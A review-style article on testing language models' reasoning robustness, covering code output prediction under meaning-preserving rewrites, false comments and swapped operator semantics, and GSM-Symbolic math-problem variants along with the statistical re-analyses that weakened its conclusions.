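No single rewrite lowered any model's score by more than about 8 points. But results on individual programs can change while the average barely moves, so Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also counted the programs for which a model got at least one version right. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.0% of the original LiveCodeBench programs, but 93.1% in at least one version. SemCoder rose from 48.0% to 84.6%. The increases were smaller on CRUXEval, perhaps because the models had seen its functions in training. Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 59.8% to 73.4% there. Orvalho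 and Kwiatkowska interpret the increases as a sign of instability, since a model that understood the code would solve the same programs in every version.

This measure can rise even if the rewrites make no difference, because it counts a program as solved if the model gets any version right. Each rewrite produced up to two versions of a program, so a model could have eleven chances at it. If it had a 20% chance of being right on each of eleven independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 91% of the time. However, the team set the models to answer with little randomness, so the rewrites probably caused much of the increase. Asking the models about the unchanged program eleven times would have shown how much.

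When only one variable was renamed, Qwen2.5-Coder's average score on the LiveCodeBench programs stayed at 62%, but its results on individual programs changed. For 20.9% of all the programs, it failed the original and solved a renamed version. Since the average didn't change, renaming must also have turned about as many right answers into wrong ones. Allowing for the two renamed versions per program, this happened for roughly 10% to 21% of the programs.

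### Right answers with wrong explanations

The prompt also asked each model to explain its prediction. For LiveCodeBench, human experts read the explanations and judged whether the correct predictions rested on sound reasoning. A model can be right for a bad reason. For example, it might wrongly say that the function above skips odd numbers and still give the correct result for a list with no odd numbers.

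| Model | Correct predictions (% of questions) | Unsound reasoning (% of correct predictions) | Solved in at least one version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 41.13 | 60.90 | 64.9 |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 38.62 | about 50 | 66.8 |
| Mistral (7B) | 31.95 | 49.67 | 44.7 |
| GraniteCode (8B) | 34.03 | 42.34 | 46.8 |
| SemCoder (7B) | 48.01 | 16.08 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.00 | 12.79 | 93.1 |

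Llama 3.2 reasoned unsoundly in 60.90% of its correct predictions, or about 120 out of 197. If only correct answers with sound reasoning counted, its accuracy would fall from 41% to 16%, and Qwen2.5-Coder's would fall from 62% to 54%.

A model may settle on a value first and then write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it got there, so a faulty explanation can accompany a correct calculation as well as a lucky guess. People can also disagree about whether an explanation is sound, especially when it is vague. But a developer who asks a model why a program returns 7 can rely only on the explanation, and for half of these models it was wrong about half the time or more, even when the answer was right.

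The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile if both measure understanding. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder gave the soundest explanations, yet they gained the most from extra versions, which would make them the least stable of the six. Mistral reasoned unsoundly half the time and gained only 13 points. A likely reason is that the better models have more programs they can solve in some versions but not others, while a weak model fails most programs in every version. A model may therefore score low on instability just because it is consistently wrong.

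### False comments and hints

*CodeCrash* used the same two benchmarks to test 17 other models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of its changes alter the code itself. One replaces all names with neutral ones such as "Var_1", another rewrites conditions in a roundabout way, and the third inserts useless code, such as branches that can never run. The other changes add false statements in English. GPT-4o wrote these, and the researchers checked that they were false. They take the form of comments, which Python ignores, print statements, which display a message as the program runs, or a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

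The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, when the models had to answer without working through the steps.

| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | −2.38 | −8.20 |
| Roundabout conditions | −1.47 | −1.90 |
| Useless code | −7.99 | −3.89 |
| All three together | −13.17 | −15.50 |
| False comments | −11.98 | −15.96 |
| False print statements | −12.28 | −14.95 |
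| False hints | −7.09 | −17.83 |

Neutral names hurt performance far more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval because LiveCodeBench functions have informative names, while every CRUXEval function is already called "f". A name like "minPossibleSum" helps a model guess what the function returns, and renaming removes that clue. The 479 LiveCodeBench questions come from only 85 programs, so their results are far from independent.

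Models lost less of their score when they worked step by step. The published summary of *CodeCrash* reports an average loss of 23.2% of the original score without written steps and 13.8% with them. The benefit was largest for false hints, where the loss fell from 19.7% to 6.2%, and smallest for print statements, where it fell from 23.6% to 19.6%. Models that trace a program line by line also trace the print statements, so the false messages become part of their reasoning.

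The Python interpreter ignores comments, so adding a false one doesn't change what a function returns. (A print statement changes what the program displays, but not what it returns.) However, the model now sees a comment that contradicts the code, which in real software often means that the code has a bug and the comment describes what it should do. A model that relied on the comment would be wrong when predicting the return value but might be right in a code review. The relation is therefore valid only for questions about what the code actually does.

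The researchers tried to remove this ambiguity by telling three models to ignore comments and anything else that was not code. The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o scored 64.5% on the clean LiveCodeBench programs, 45.7% with false comments added, and 45.9% with both the comments and the instruction. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score on programs with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below its 92.1% on the clean programs. Uncertainty about whether to trust the comments or the code therefore cannot fully explain the loss.

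Models trained to reason at length before answering resisted most of the changes, but false hints still lowered their accuracy or made them reason for much longer. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 99% to 79% on LiveCodeBench at low reasoning effort, and from 100% to 72% at high effort, so extra reasoning made it easier to mislead. Alibaba's QwQ-32B lost only about 1 point but used more than twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). On 4 of the 479 questions, it wrote over 32,000 tokens. In the cases the researchers examined, its output first reached the correct result, then mentioned the hint, expressed doubt and repeated the calculation until it contained "Hmm" thousands of times. *CodeCrash* calls this failure "Reasoning Collapse". Four cases are too few to say how common it is, and a limit on output length would cap the number of tokens used.

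Newer models did much better, and by 2025 short programs with misleading comments were no longer much of a test for the strongest ones. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of changes to fresh questions from two programming websites. GPT-5's score changed by 0.0% on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 1.0%. Reasoning alone did not make a model this robust, since false comments still lowered o4-mini's score by 13.6% and Qwen3-235B's by 27.6%.

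### Changing the rules of the language

A model can pass all these tests and still rely partly on the usual meanings of symbols, adding whenever it sees a plus sign, which gives the right result in ordinary Python. To find out whether it can follow rules instead, a tester can change what the symbols mean, so that the same code has a different correct answer.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues did this with a small C-like language in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026). Their prompt contains the language's grammar, a numbered list of formal rules for what each operation does, and a program. The model must state whether the program runs successfully and, if not, which rule describes the error. The team took 491 working programs and made five broken versions of each: one divides by zero, one takes a remainder after division by zero, one uses an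 undeclared variable, and two have a "break" or "continue" command outside a loop.

In one condition, familiar operators swap meanings. Plus means subtract, the multiplication sign means divide, and "less than" means "greater than", so the expression 3045 * 0, which is harmless in C, becomes a division by zero. In the other condition, unfamiliar symbols such as stars and triangles replace the operators and keywords, and the rules define each symbol. These programs do exactly what they did before, so the second condition is a severe form of renaming.

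All the models were open-weight, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are some of the results on the programs that people wrote, as percentages, with the simpler of two sets of formal rules:

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written steps | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with written steps | 99 | 81 | 72 |
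| Ministral 3 14B, without steps | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, without steps | 45 | 22 | 6 |

The median loss across all models and both sets of rules was 19 points for swapped operators and 32 for invented symbols. Longer programs were harder in every condition. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 89% under the ordinary rules, 58% with swapped operators and 68% with invented symbols.

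Swapping operators probably looks like the milder change here because of how the test was designed. Only one of the five planted errors, division by zero, directly involves an operator whose meaning changed. A model that ignored the new rules could still classify about five in six programs (83%) correctly. The three best models scored between 71% and 81% with swapped operators, so their results are little evidence that they followed the new rules at all. Marinov and colleagues also found that the models became worse at spotting division by zero in particular.

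*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a task that depends more on the rules. It asked models for the final value of every variable, which is usually wrong if the model adds where it should subtract. Swapped operators lowered scores more than invented symbols did. When it wrote out its steps, Qwen2.5 32B fell from 77% to 8% with swapped operators, but only to 56% with invented symbols. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 100% to 41% with swapped operators and 84% with invented symbols, and GPT-5-mini fell from 99% to 79% and 94%. Most of the models could match the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, so they had not simply failed to read the notation.

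Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% with swapped operators, down from 100%. It could not have scored that high out of habit, so this is good evidence that it was applying the rules it had been given. On the long generated programs, its score fell from 69% to 26%. People would probably make mistakes too if a plus sign meant minus for several hundred lines, so this drop is better evidence about the model's reliability than about whether it understood the rules.

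### Code in a familiar style

Scripts that rename a variable or swap two branches leave most of a program unchanged, whereas two authors who solve the same problem independently may write programs that look nothing alike. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) had five models write solutions to the same programming problems and kept only the problems that all five solved. Each model then predicted the outputs of its own programs and of the other four models' programs.

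Every model did best on its own code. On 152 problems from HumanEval, an older benchmark of short programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own programs but 48.7% on those by OpenAI's o1 at low reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.7% on DeepSeek-V3's programs, its lowest result on any model's code, so those programs weren't just easier to follow. The gaps were smaller on harder problems from LiveCodeBench, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 48.8% on its own code and between 36.9% and 42.7% on other models' code.

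The scoring exaggerates these gaps because, as with the strict scores for neighbouring inputs, a program counted as correct only if the model got every test case right. HumanEval had about seven test cases per program.

Gao and his co-authors attribute the gaps mainly to style. They tested this by having each model rewrite the other models' code before predicting its output. Rewriting raised DeepSeek-V3's score on o1's programs from 48.7% to 53.9%, a small part of the gap to 85.5%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained more on GPT-4o-mini's programs, from 67.1% to 78.9%, while GPT-4o-mini lost 4 points on DeepSeek-R1's programs. Style seems to matter, but the experiment does not show that it accounts for most of the difference. A model can also introduce errors while rewriting, and it may have trouble rewriting the same passages it has trouble following.

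*ReMind* describes a system that uses those errors to correct the model. The model traces both the original program and its rewritten versions, and the system checks the traces against a map of the paths each program can take. Where a trace conflicts with the map, the model gets feedback and tries again. This resembles differential testing, with the model's own traces in place of rival programs. DeepSeek-V3's average on HumanEval rose from 59.2% to 91.6%, and its scores then varied much less with who had written the code.

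### Training for consistency

If a model fails these tests, its developers can train it on similar ones. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the model that had given the soundest explanations in the Oxford study. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. They use "consistency" to mean agreement between the model's written steps and the program's real execution, not agreement between rewritten versions.

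The model divides a program into blocks and states the values of the variables after each one. For a trace in the required format, the reward for the steps is

2 × (Σₜ wₜ δ₁δ₂…δₜ) / (Σₜ wₜ)

where δₜ is 1 if block t and the values after it are right and 0 otherwise, and wₜ is a weight that gives more credit for blocks with more branches. Because the δs multiply, nothing after the first mistake earns a reward. With four blocks of equal weight and a mistake in the third, the reward is 2 × 2/4 = 1. The final answer earns up to 2 more points, but only if every step was right, so a lucky guess earns nothing.

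Average accuracy on three output-prediction tests rose to 82.57%, from 66.42% for the untrained model using the same format with one worked example. Most of this gain did not depend on checking the steps, since training that rewarded only the final answer reached 80.56%. Adding the reward for the steps raised accuracy to 81.48%, and a better way of choosing which attempts to continue accounted for the rest.

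The steps improved more than the answers. The average share of blocks the model completed before its first mistake rose from 14.62% to 55.08%. A flawless trace counts as 100%, so at most about 55% of the traces can have been flawless. If this average and the answer accuracy cover the same questions, the model reached the right answer through a faulty trace on at least 27% of the questions, or a third of those it got right. Some of those faults may be trivial, such as dividing the program into different blocks. This check is also much stricter than the human experts, who had found unsound reasoning behind only 12.79% of the same model's correct predictions before any of this training.

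Better scores on the trained task could come from learning its format and typical programs, so Qin and colleagues also tested the model on tasks it had not trained on. Its average rose by 5.33 points in mathematics and 3.11 points in output prediction across 17 programming languages. Its score for writing new code barely changed (+0.13 points), and its scores fell slightly on two of four tests about what happens inside a running program. The gains in mathematics suggest that the model learned something more general than the trained task. Its answers also grew from about 693 to 1,118 tokens after training, so part of what it learned may be to write out more of its work.

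*SemRep* (2026) comes closer to training on the rewrites themselves. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to transform programs, with rewards based on running tests, and reports a 6.7% improvement in robustness to meaning-preserving changes. Since both the training and the evaluation involve such changes, the improvement could reflect better reasoning or just practice at ignoring certain edits. A more convincing experiment would train the model on some rewrites, such as renaming and swapped branches, and test it on others it had not seen in training. It should also test swapped operators, because a model that had only learned to ignore surface changes would still treat every plus sign as addition.

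## School mathematics problems with the names and numbers changed

Testers can change a school mathematics word problem in much the same ways as they change a program. Changing the numbers makes a new question with its own answer, like giving a program a neighbouring input. The answer stays the same if only a name changes, as it does when a programmer renames a variable. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made both kinds of change, tested 25 language models on the changed problems and concluded that the models probably did not reason. The paper, mostly by researchers at Apple, drew millions of views online, but two statistical re-examinations and a re-run of its most dramatic test have since weakened its conclusion considerably.

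### One problem turned into a template

The problems come from GSM8K, a 2021 collection of more than 8,000 questions that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one of them, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The solver must find how many balls came in the tube.

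To make a template, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the name and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions to keep the question sensible. In this example, the counts of the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. A program then draws random values that meet the conditions and works out the answer.

| Quantity | Original problem | Range in the template | One variant |
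|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | a list of names | Valeria |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

The team made templates from 100 problems and generated 50 variants of each, which gave 5,000 questions, or 50 tests of 100 questions. They read ten random variants of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. A template needs careful work only once and can then produce as many new questions, with answers, as a tester wants, but a mistake in the template recurs in all its variants.

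### The results of 2024

Each model received eight worked examples before every question and had to write out its steps. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 25 models, in percent.

| Model | Original 100 | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
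| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did somewhat worse on the variants than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. A model's score also varied between sets of 100 variants, although the steps needed to solve each problem never changed. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets differed by about 15 points.

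The third and fourth columns of scores are for harder problems, made by adding clauses to the original ones. One original problem asks for the price of a phone call whose per-minute rate drops after 10 minutes. The first added clause lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, and the second takes 25% off any bill above $10. These problems take more work to solve, so a model that scores lower on them has not contradicted itself.

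The results in the last column drew the most attention. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but should not change the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question gives today's prices for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off the bill. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause made little difference to the accuracy of several of them.

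The paper hypothesized that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce the solution steps they had seen in training. Its results supported this hypothesis, but the evidence was uneven even in 2024, because GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed.

### How much variation to expect

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, began with the 15-point spread between sets of variants. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

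√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart by luck alone. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% on the variants with a standard deviation of 2.99, less than the 4.07 that this calculation gives for its average. The spread is smaller because every set uses the same 100 templates, so an easy template is easy all 50 times.

The same reasoning explains why the spread grew when extra clauses made the problems harder. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so scores that fall from 90% towards 50% must become more variable. Mirzadeh and colleagues had interpreted the growing spread as a sign that pattern matching was becoming harder for the models.

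They had also found that the drop on the variants was statistically significant for most models. But their test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, when it is an estimate with a standard deviation of about 4 points for a model near 80%. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this, 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2), one did significantly better (Llama 3 8B), and the other 21 showed no clear difference. Using one model from each of seven families, they found weak evidence of an overall drop (p = 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest).

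Two of those four significant results, the 2024 paper's largest drop and its only significant gain, may come from a copying mistake. In the paper's full results, the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B have the same score on the variants, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score on the variants, 74.6%. Both results disappeared in a later re-run, where Gemma 7B scored 47.7% on the variants, almost level with its 48% on the originals, and Llama 3 8B scored 47.4%, below its 55%.

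Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that no variant of the toys problem can have the original numbers, because the total of 62 and the answer of 14 lie outside the template's ranges. The variants therefore involve bigger sums. To estimate the effect, the team measured how often two small models got bare additions wrong and applied those error rates to the problem's three calculations. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points that the model lost in the 2024 test. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't establish the cause of an average over 100 templates, but it shows that a model might set up every problem correctly and still score lower on the variants.

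In a reply added to a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a pupil who understands a problem solves it every time, apart from rare slips, rather than with an 80% chance, and still solves it when the name Sophie is changed to Valeria. A model that solved the original should therefore solve every version in which only the names differ, but Gemma 2 9B did not.

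This argument is better than the one about average scores, and it holds even if the average doesn't drop. It resembles the finding by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska that renaming a variable changed which programs a model could solve. Bigger numbers can't be the explanation, since the arithmetic stays the same. But the argument shows that a model is unreliable, which is a weaker claim than that it cannot reason, and Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that people also sometimes make mistakes.

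### Fifty variants of one problem

Ivanova's team worked only from the published averages. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models, so they knew which questions each model got right. All 20 date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 27 billion parameters.

Each model's 5,000 answers come from only 100 problem templates, so they are far from independent. For 56 of the templates, for example, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B got either every version right or every version wrong.

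Długosz and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty. For one language model, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·v + uₜ

where p is the chance of a correct answer, v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and uₜ measures how easy template t is for that language model. The term uₜ absorbs the fact that some problems are easy in every version. What remains, b, measures whether the variants of a template are harder than its original. The quantity eᵇ is an odds ratio: at 0.5, the odds of a right answer on a variant are half those on the original. To find the uncertainty, the team redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, keeping all versions of a template together, and refitted the model each time.

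Eight of the 20 language models did significantly worse on the variants. But with 20 tests at the usual 5% level, about one would look significant even if the variants made no difference. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

The other 19 models may still have lost accuracy. Each template has only one original, so a real loss of 5 points is hard to distinguish from luck, however many variants the tester adds. In the new runs, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These results are not independent, since many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same questions. If the variants happen to be a bit harder, nearly every model should lose a little. The drop in the average is probably real, but its cause is still an open question.

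The re-run also showed that scores can depend heavily on details of the system under test. Some differed from those of 2024 by more than 20 points. Gemma 2 2B, for example, got 24% of the originals right instead of 46%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not recorded the exact model versions they downloaded, and Długosz and colleagues suspect that differences in version account for much of the discrepancy.

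### Larger numbers

The toys template was fairly typical. Długosz and colleagues extracted all the whole numbers written as digits in the originals and the variants, and confirmed that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger (p < 0.001). The share of numbers below any given size differs by at most 12 percentage points between the two sets. The 2024 paper had looked at the answers and intermediate results, found more three-digit numbers among them, and judged that models could handle these easily.

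To measure how heavy the numbers in a question are, the team added up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Each extra digit in a problem's numbers adds about 1 to γ. For the original toys problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, γ is about 5.1. For Valeria's toys, it is about 7.4. On Valeria's problem, one of the models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the given total, 238, from 158 instead of subtracting 158 from 238, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error.

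Adding γ to the mixed model shows whether the variants are still harder after controlling for the size of the numbers. With γ included, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight language models that had shown a significant drop. Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers partly or fully explain the drop in several cases.

The estimates themselves support a more modest version of this. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the variants are no harder.

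| Model | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 |

On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, larger numbers account for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and 40% for Mistral, but only about a fifth for the two Gemma models. The Gemma results crossed the significance threshold without changing much. The measure of number size is also crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because it ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation required.

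### Different models, different failures

If the models had all failed for the same reason, the same remedy should have helped them all. Długosz and colleagues tested this by rewriting the eight worked examples in four other formats. One used plainer prose, and another had separate headings for the given quantities, the quantity to find and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python function, which the researchers ran so that the computer did the arithmetic. For each format except the more structured Python one, the table gives five models' accuracy, in percent, on the originals and then on the variants.

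| Model | Original format | Plainer prose | With headings | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 → 75.1 | 73.0 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 77.7 | 75.0 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 |

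Phi-2 is the clearest case. It did much worse on the variants than on the original problems in all three prose formats, but when it wrote Python programs to do the arithmetic, its accuracy on the variants rose to 66.6% and the gap disappeared. A model that can write a correct program for a new version of a problem has not just memorised the old one. Its trouble seems to be with arithmetic, although writing a program also requires it to name each quantity, which may help.

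Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2B has difficulty keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because headings that list the quantities removed the gap between its scores on the original problems and the variants. But the headings closed the gap mostly by lowering the score on the originals, from 21% to 12%, and the score on the variants improved only slightly. The model answered so few problems correctly that it is hard to diagnose the cause of its errors.

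Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer when the prompt asked for an unfamiliar format, which the researchers compare to a person failing at two tasks at once. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral showed a significant drop only with the original format, and the researchers found no explanation for this except patterns learned in training. These two models best fit the 2024 hypothesis, but even here the evidence is weak. Gemma 2 9B lost 7.9 points with the original format and 5.5 with plainer prose, and the second drop is not clearly smaller than the first.

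The researchers call these profiles hypotheses, which seems right because the results rest on 100 original questions. The profiles still make it hard to defend a single explanation for all models.

### Searching for harder variants

Random variants can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In one template, the problem is to work out how long a cook takes to peel and sauté a given number of shrimps. If she peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, then 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. The template's ranges and conditions allow about 2,100 combinations of numbers, not counting changes to the name or the food. A random sample of 50 may miss the combinations that the model gets wrong.

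Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for them. Their method starts with the model's correct answers to 200 variants of a template. As a model writes an answer, it produces long lists of internal numbers, and the researchers average these into one list, h, for each answer. They then calculate how far a new answer lies from the correct ones:

d = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average of the 200 lists and Σ describes how they vary. A large d means that the model's internal state was unlike its usual state when it gets this problem right. For Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer had a larger d than a right one about 80% of the time.

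The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 variants with the largest d, and repeats this for 15 rounds, with some random variants mixed in. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's median accuracy across templates was zero on the variants the search had kept. The table compares all the variants the search tried with an equal number of random ones.

| Model | Drop from original problems, random variants (%) | Drop from original problems, variants from the search (%) |
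|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Llama 3.1 70B was the sturdiest of the seven models, with a drop of 2.3% on the variants from the search.

The template guarantees that each of these problems has a known answer and the same solution steps, so the failures are real. However, the score d is computed from the model's answer, and a faulty answer is itself unusual, so the search partly selects errors that the model has already made. From low accuracy on the selected problems, a tester can learn that failures exist and where to find them, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. Problems with the same logic can also differ in difficulty, since the search can choose awkward numbers. In the examples that Mondorf and colleagues inspected, answers with a moderate d typically contained small arithmetic mistakes, while those with the largest d were often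 badly wrong.

The hard variants are also useful for training. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest third of the problems it had failed raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 83.0% on variants of templates it had not trained on. Training on the easiest third raised its accuracy to only 72.9%.

### When an irrelevant clause may be relevant

The statistical objections don't apply to the test with the extra clause. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it, and GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% is far too large to be luck. The doubt is about the metamorphic relation itself. The answer should stay the same only if the clause is irrelevant, and a reader may reasonably wonder why anyone would mention small kiwis unless they were meant to be left out of the total. If the clause could change the answer, the violation is a false positive.

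In March 2026, researchers re-ran the test with the 2024 version of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had released the ordinary variants but not the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses in the style of the three published examples. This gave 945 usable questions. Accuracy on these fell about as steeply as it had in 2024.

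The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5.5, to sort the clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and actually relevant. It judged only 117 of the 945 to be truly irrelevant. One of these offered a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. One of the rejected clauses said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three, which would plausibly change his total. The three models lost between 0 and 2 points on the remaining 117 questions, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

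The same older model, GPT-4o, failed with one set of clauses and succeeded with the other, so improvements in models since 2024 cannot explain the difference.

For a model that is right about 95% of the time, chance would move the score on 117 questions by about 2 points. The re-run is therefore large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but too small to rule out one of 3 or 4.

The selection of the 117 is a bigger worry. Claude Opus also sorted the clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 had accepted 12%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two careful judges of the same property should agree more than that. But the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, so the finding does not depend on using the stricter judge.

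Both judges are language models, however, and may have kept only the clauses that language models easily dismiss. The clause about small kiwis, unlike the one about a discount on 50 anchors, doesn't include a reason to ignore it, but most people would still count the small kiwis and say that Oliver has 190. If the judges rejected clauses like that one, they removed some fair questions along with the unfair ones. Asking people to solve the same questions would help settle this, because a model that uses a clause most people ignore has made a mistake. The re-run also cannot show how many of the 2024 questions were ambiguous, because nobody outside the original team has them.

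For each irrelevant clause, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds a harmless one that contains the same digits but has no bearing on the calculation, such as a descriptive detail. These harmless clauses still lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the models wrote out their steps, about half the loss from the irrelevant clauses, and by 6.7 points when they did not. Harmless clauses without digits made no measurable difference.

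An irrelevant number therefore lowers accuracy somewhat even when nothing in the sentence suggests using it, which is hard to explain as a sensible reading of an ambiguous question. The rest of the loss depends on what the clause appears to mean. It could come from real ambiguity or from a tendency to turn every statement into a calculation, and the comparison does not show which.

### The same problems in fifteen languages

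Templates can also show whether a model that solves a problem in English solves it in other languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, October 2026) translated the 100 templates into 14 languages, from Danish and Icelandic to Japanese and Marathi. Including the English originals, there are 1,500 templates with 20 variants each, or 30,000 questions. Native speakers made the translations with help from language models, and adapted currencies and units so that the problems would sound natural.

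The team also repaired the templates. Automatic checks now confirm that each one can reproduce its original problem, which the 2024 toys template could not. They also reviewed by hand every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong. One question asked how much more likely one roll of the dice was than another. The team reworded it because "200 percent" and "25 percentage points" were both defensible answers.

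They then tested open-weight models of many sizes and used a mixed model to find out what predicts a correct answer, allowing for differences between templates, languages, models and model families. The coefficients below are changes in the log-odds of a correct answer, on a common scale.

| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 1.77 |
| Number of web pages in the language | 0.77 |
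| Reasoning switched on | 0.67 |
| Grammatical distance from English | −0.25 |

An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of web text in a language about doubles the odds of a correct answer. The team estimates that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Larger models and reasoning both narrow the gap between languages with a lot of web text and those with little, but they do little for languages whose grammar is far from that of English. The finding about grammar calls for some caution, because models also tend to split text in these languages into more pieces, and the analysis cannot separate the two effects.

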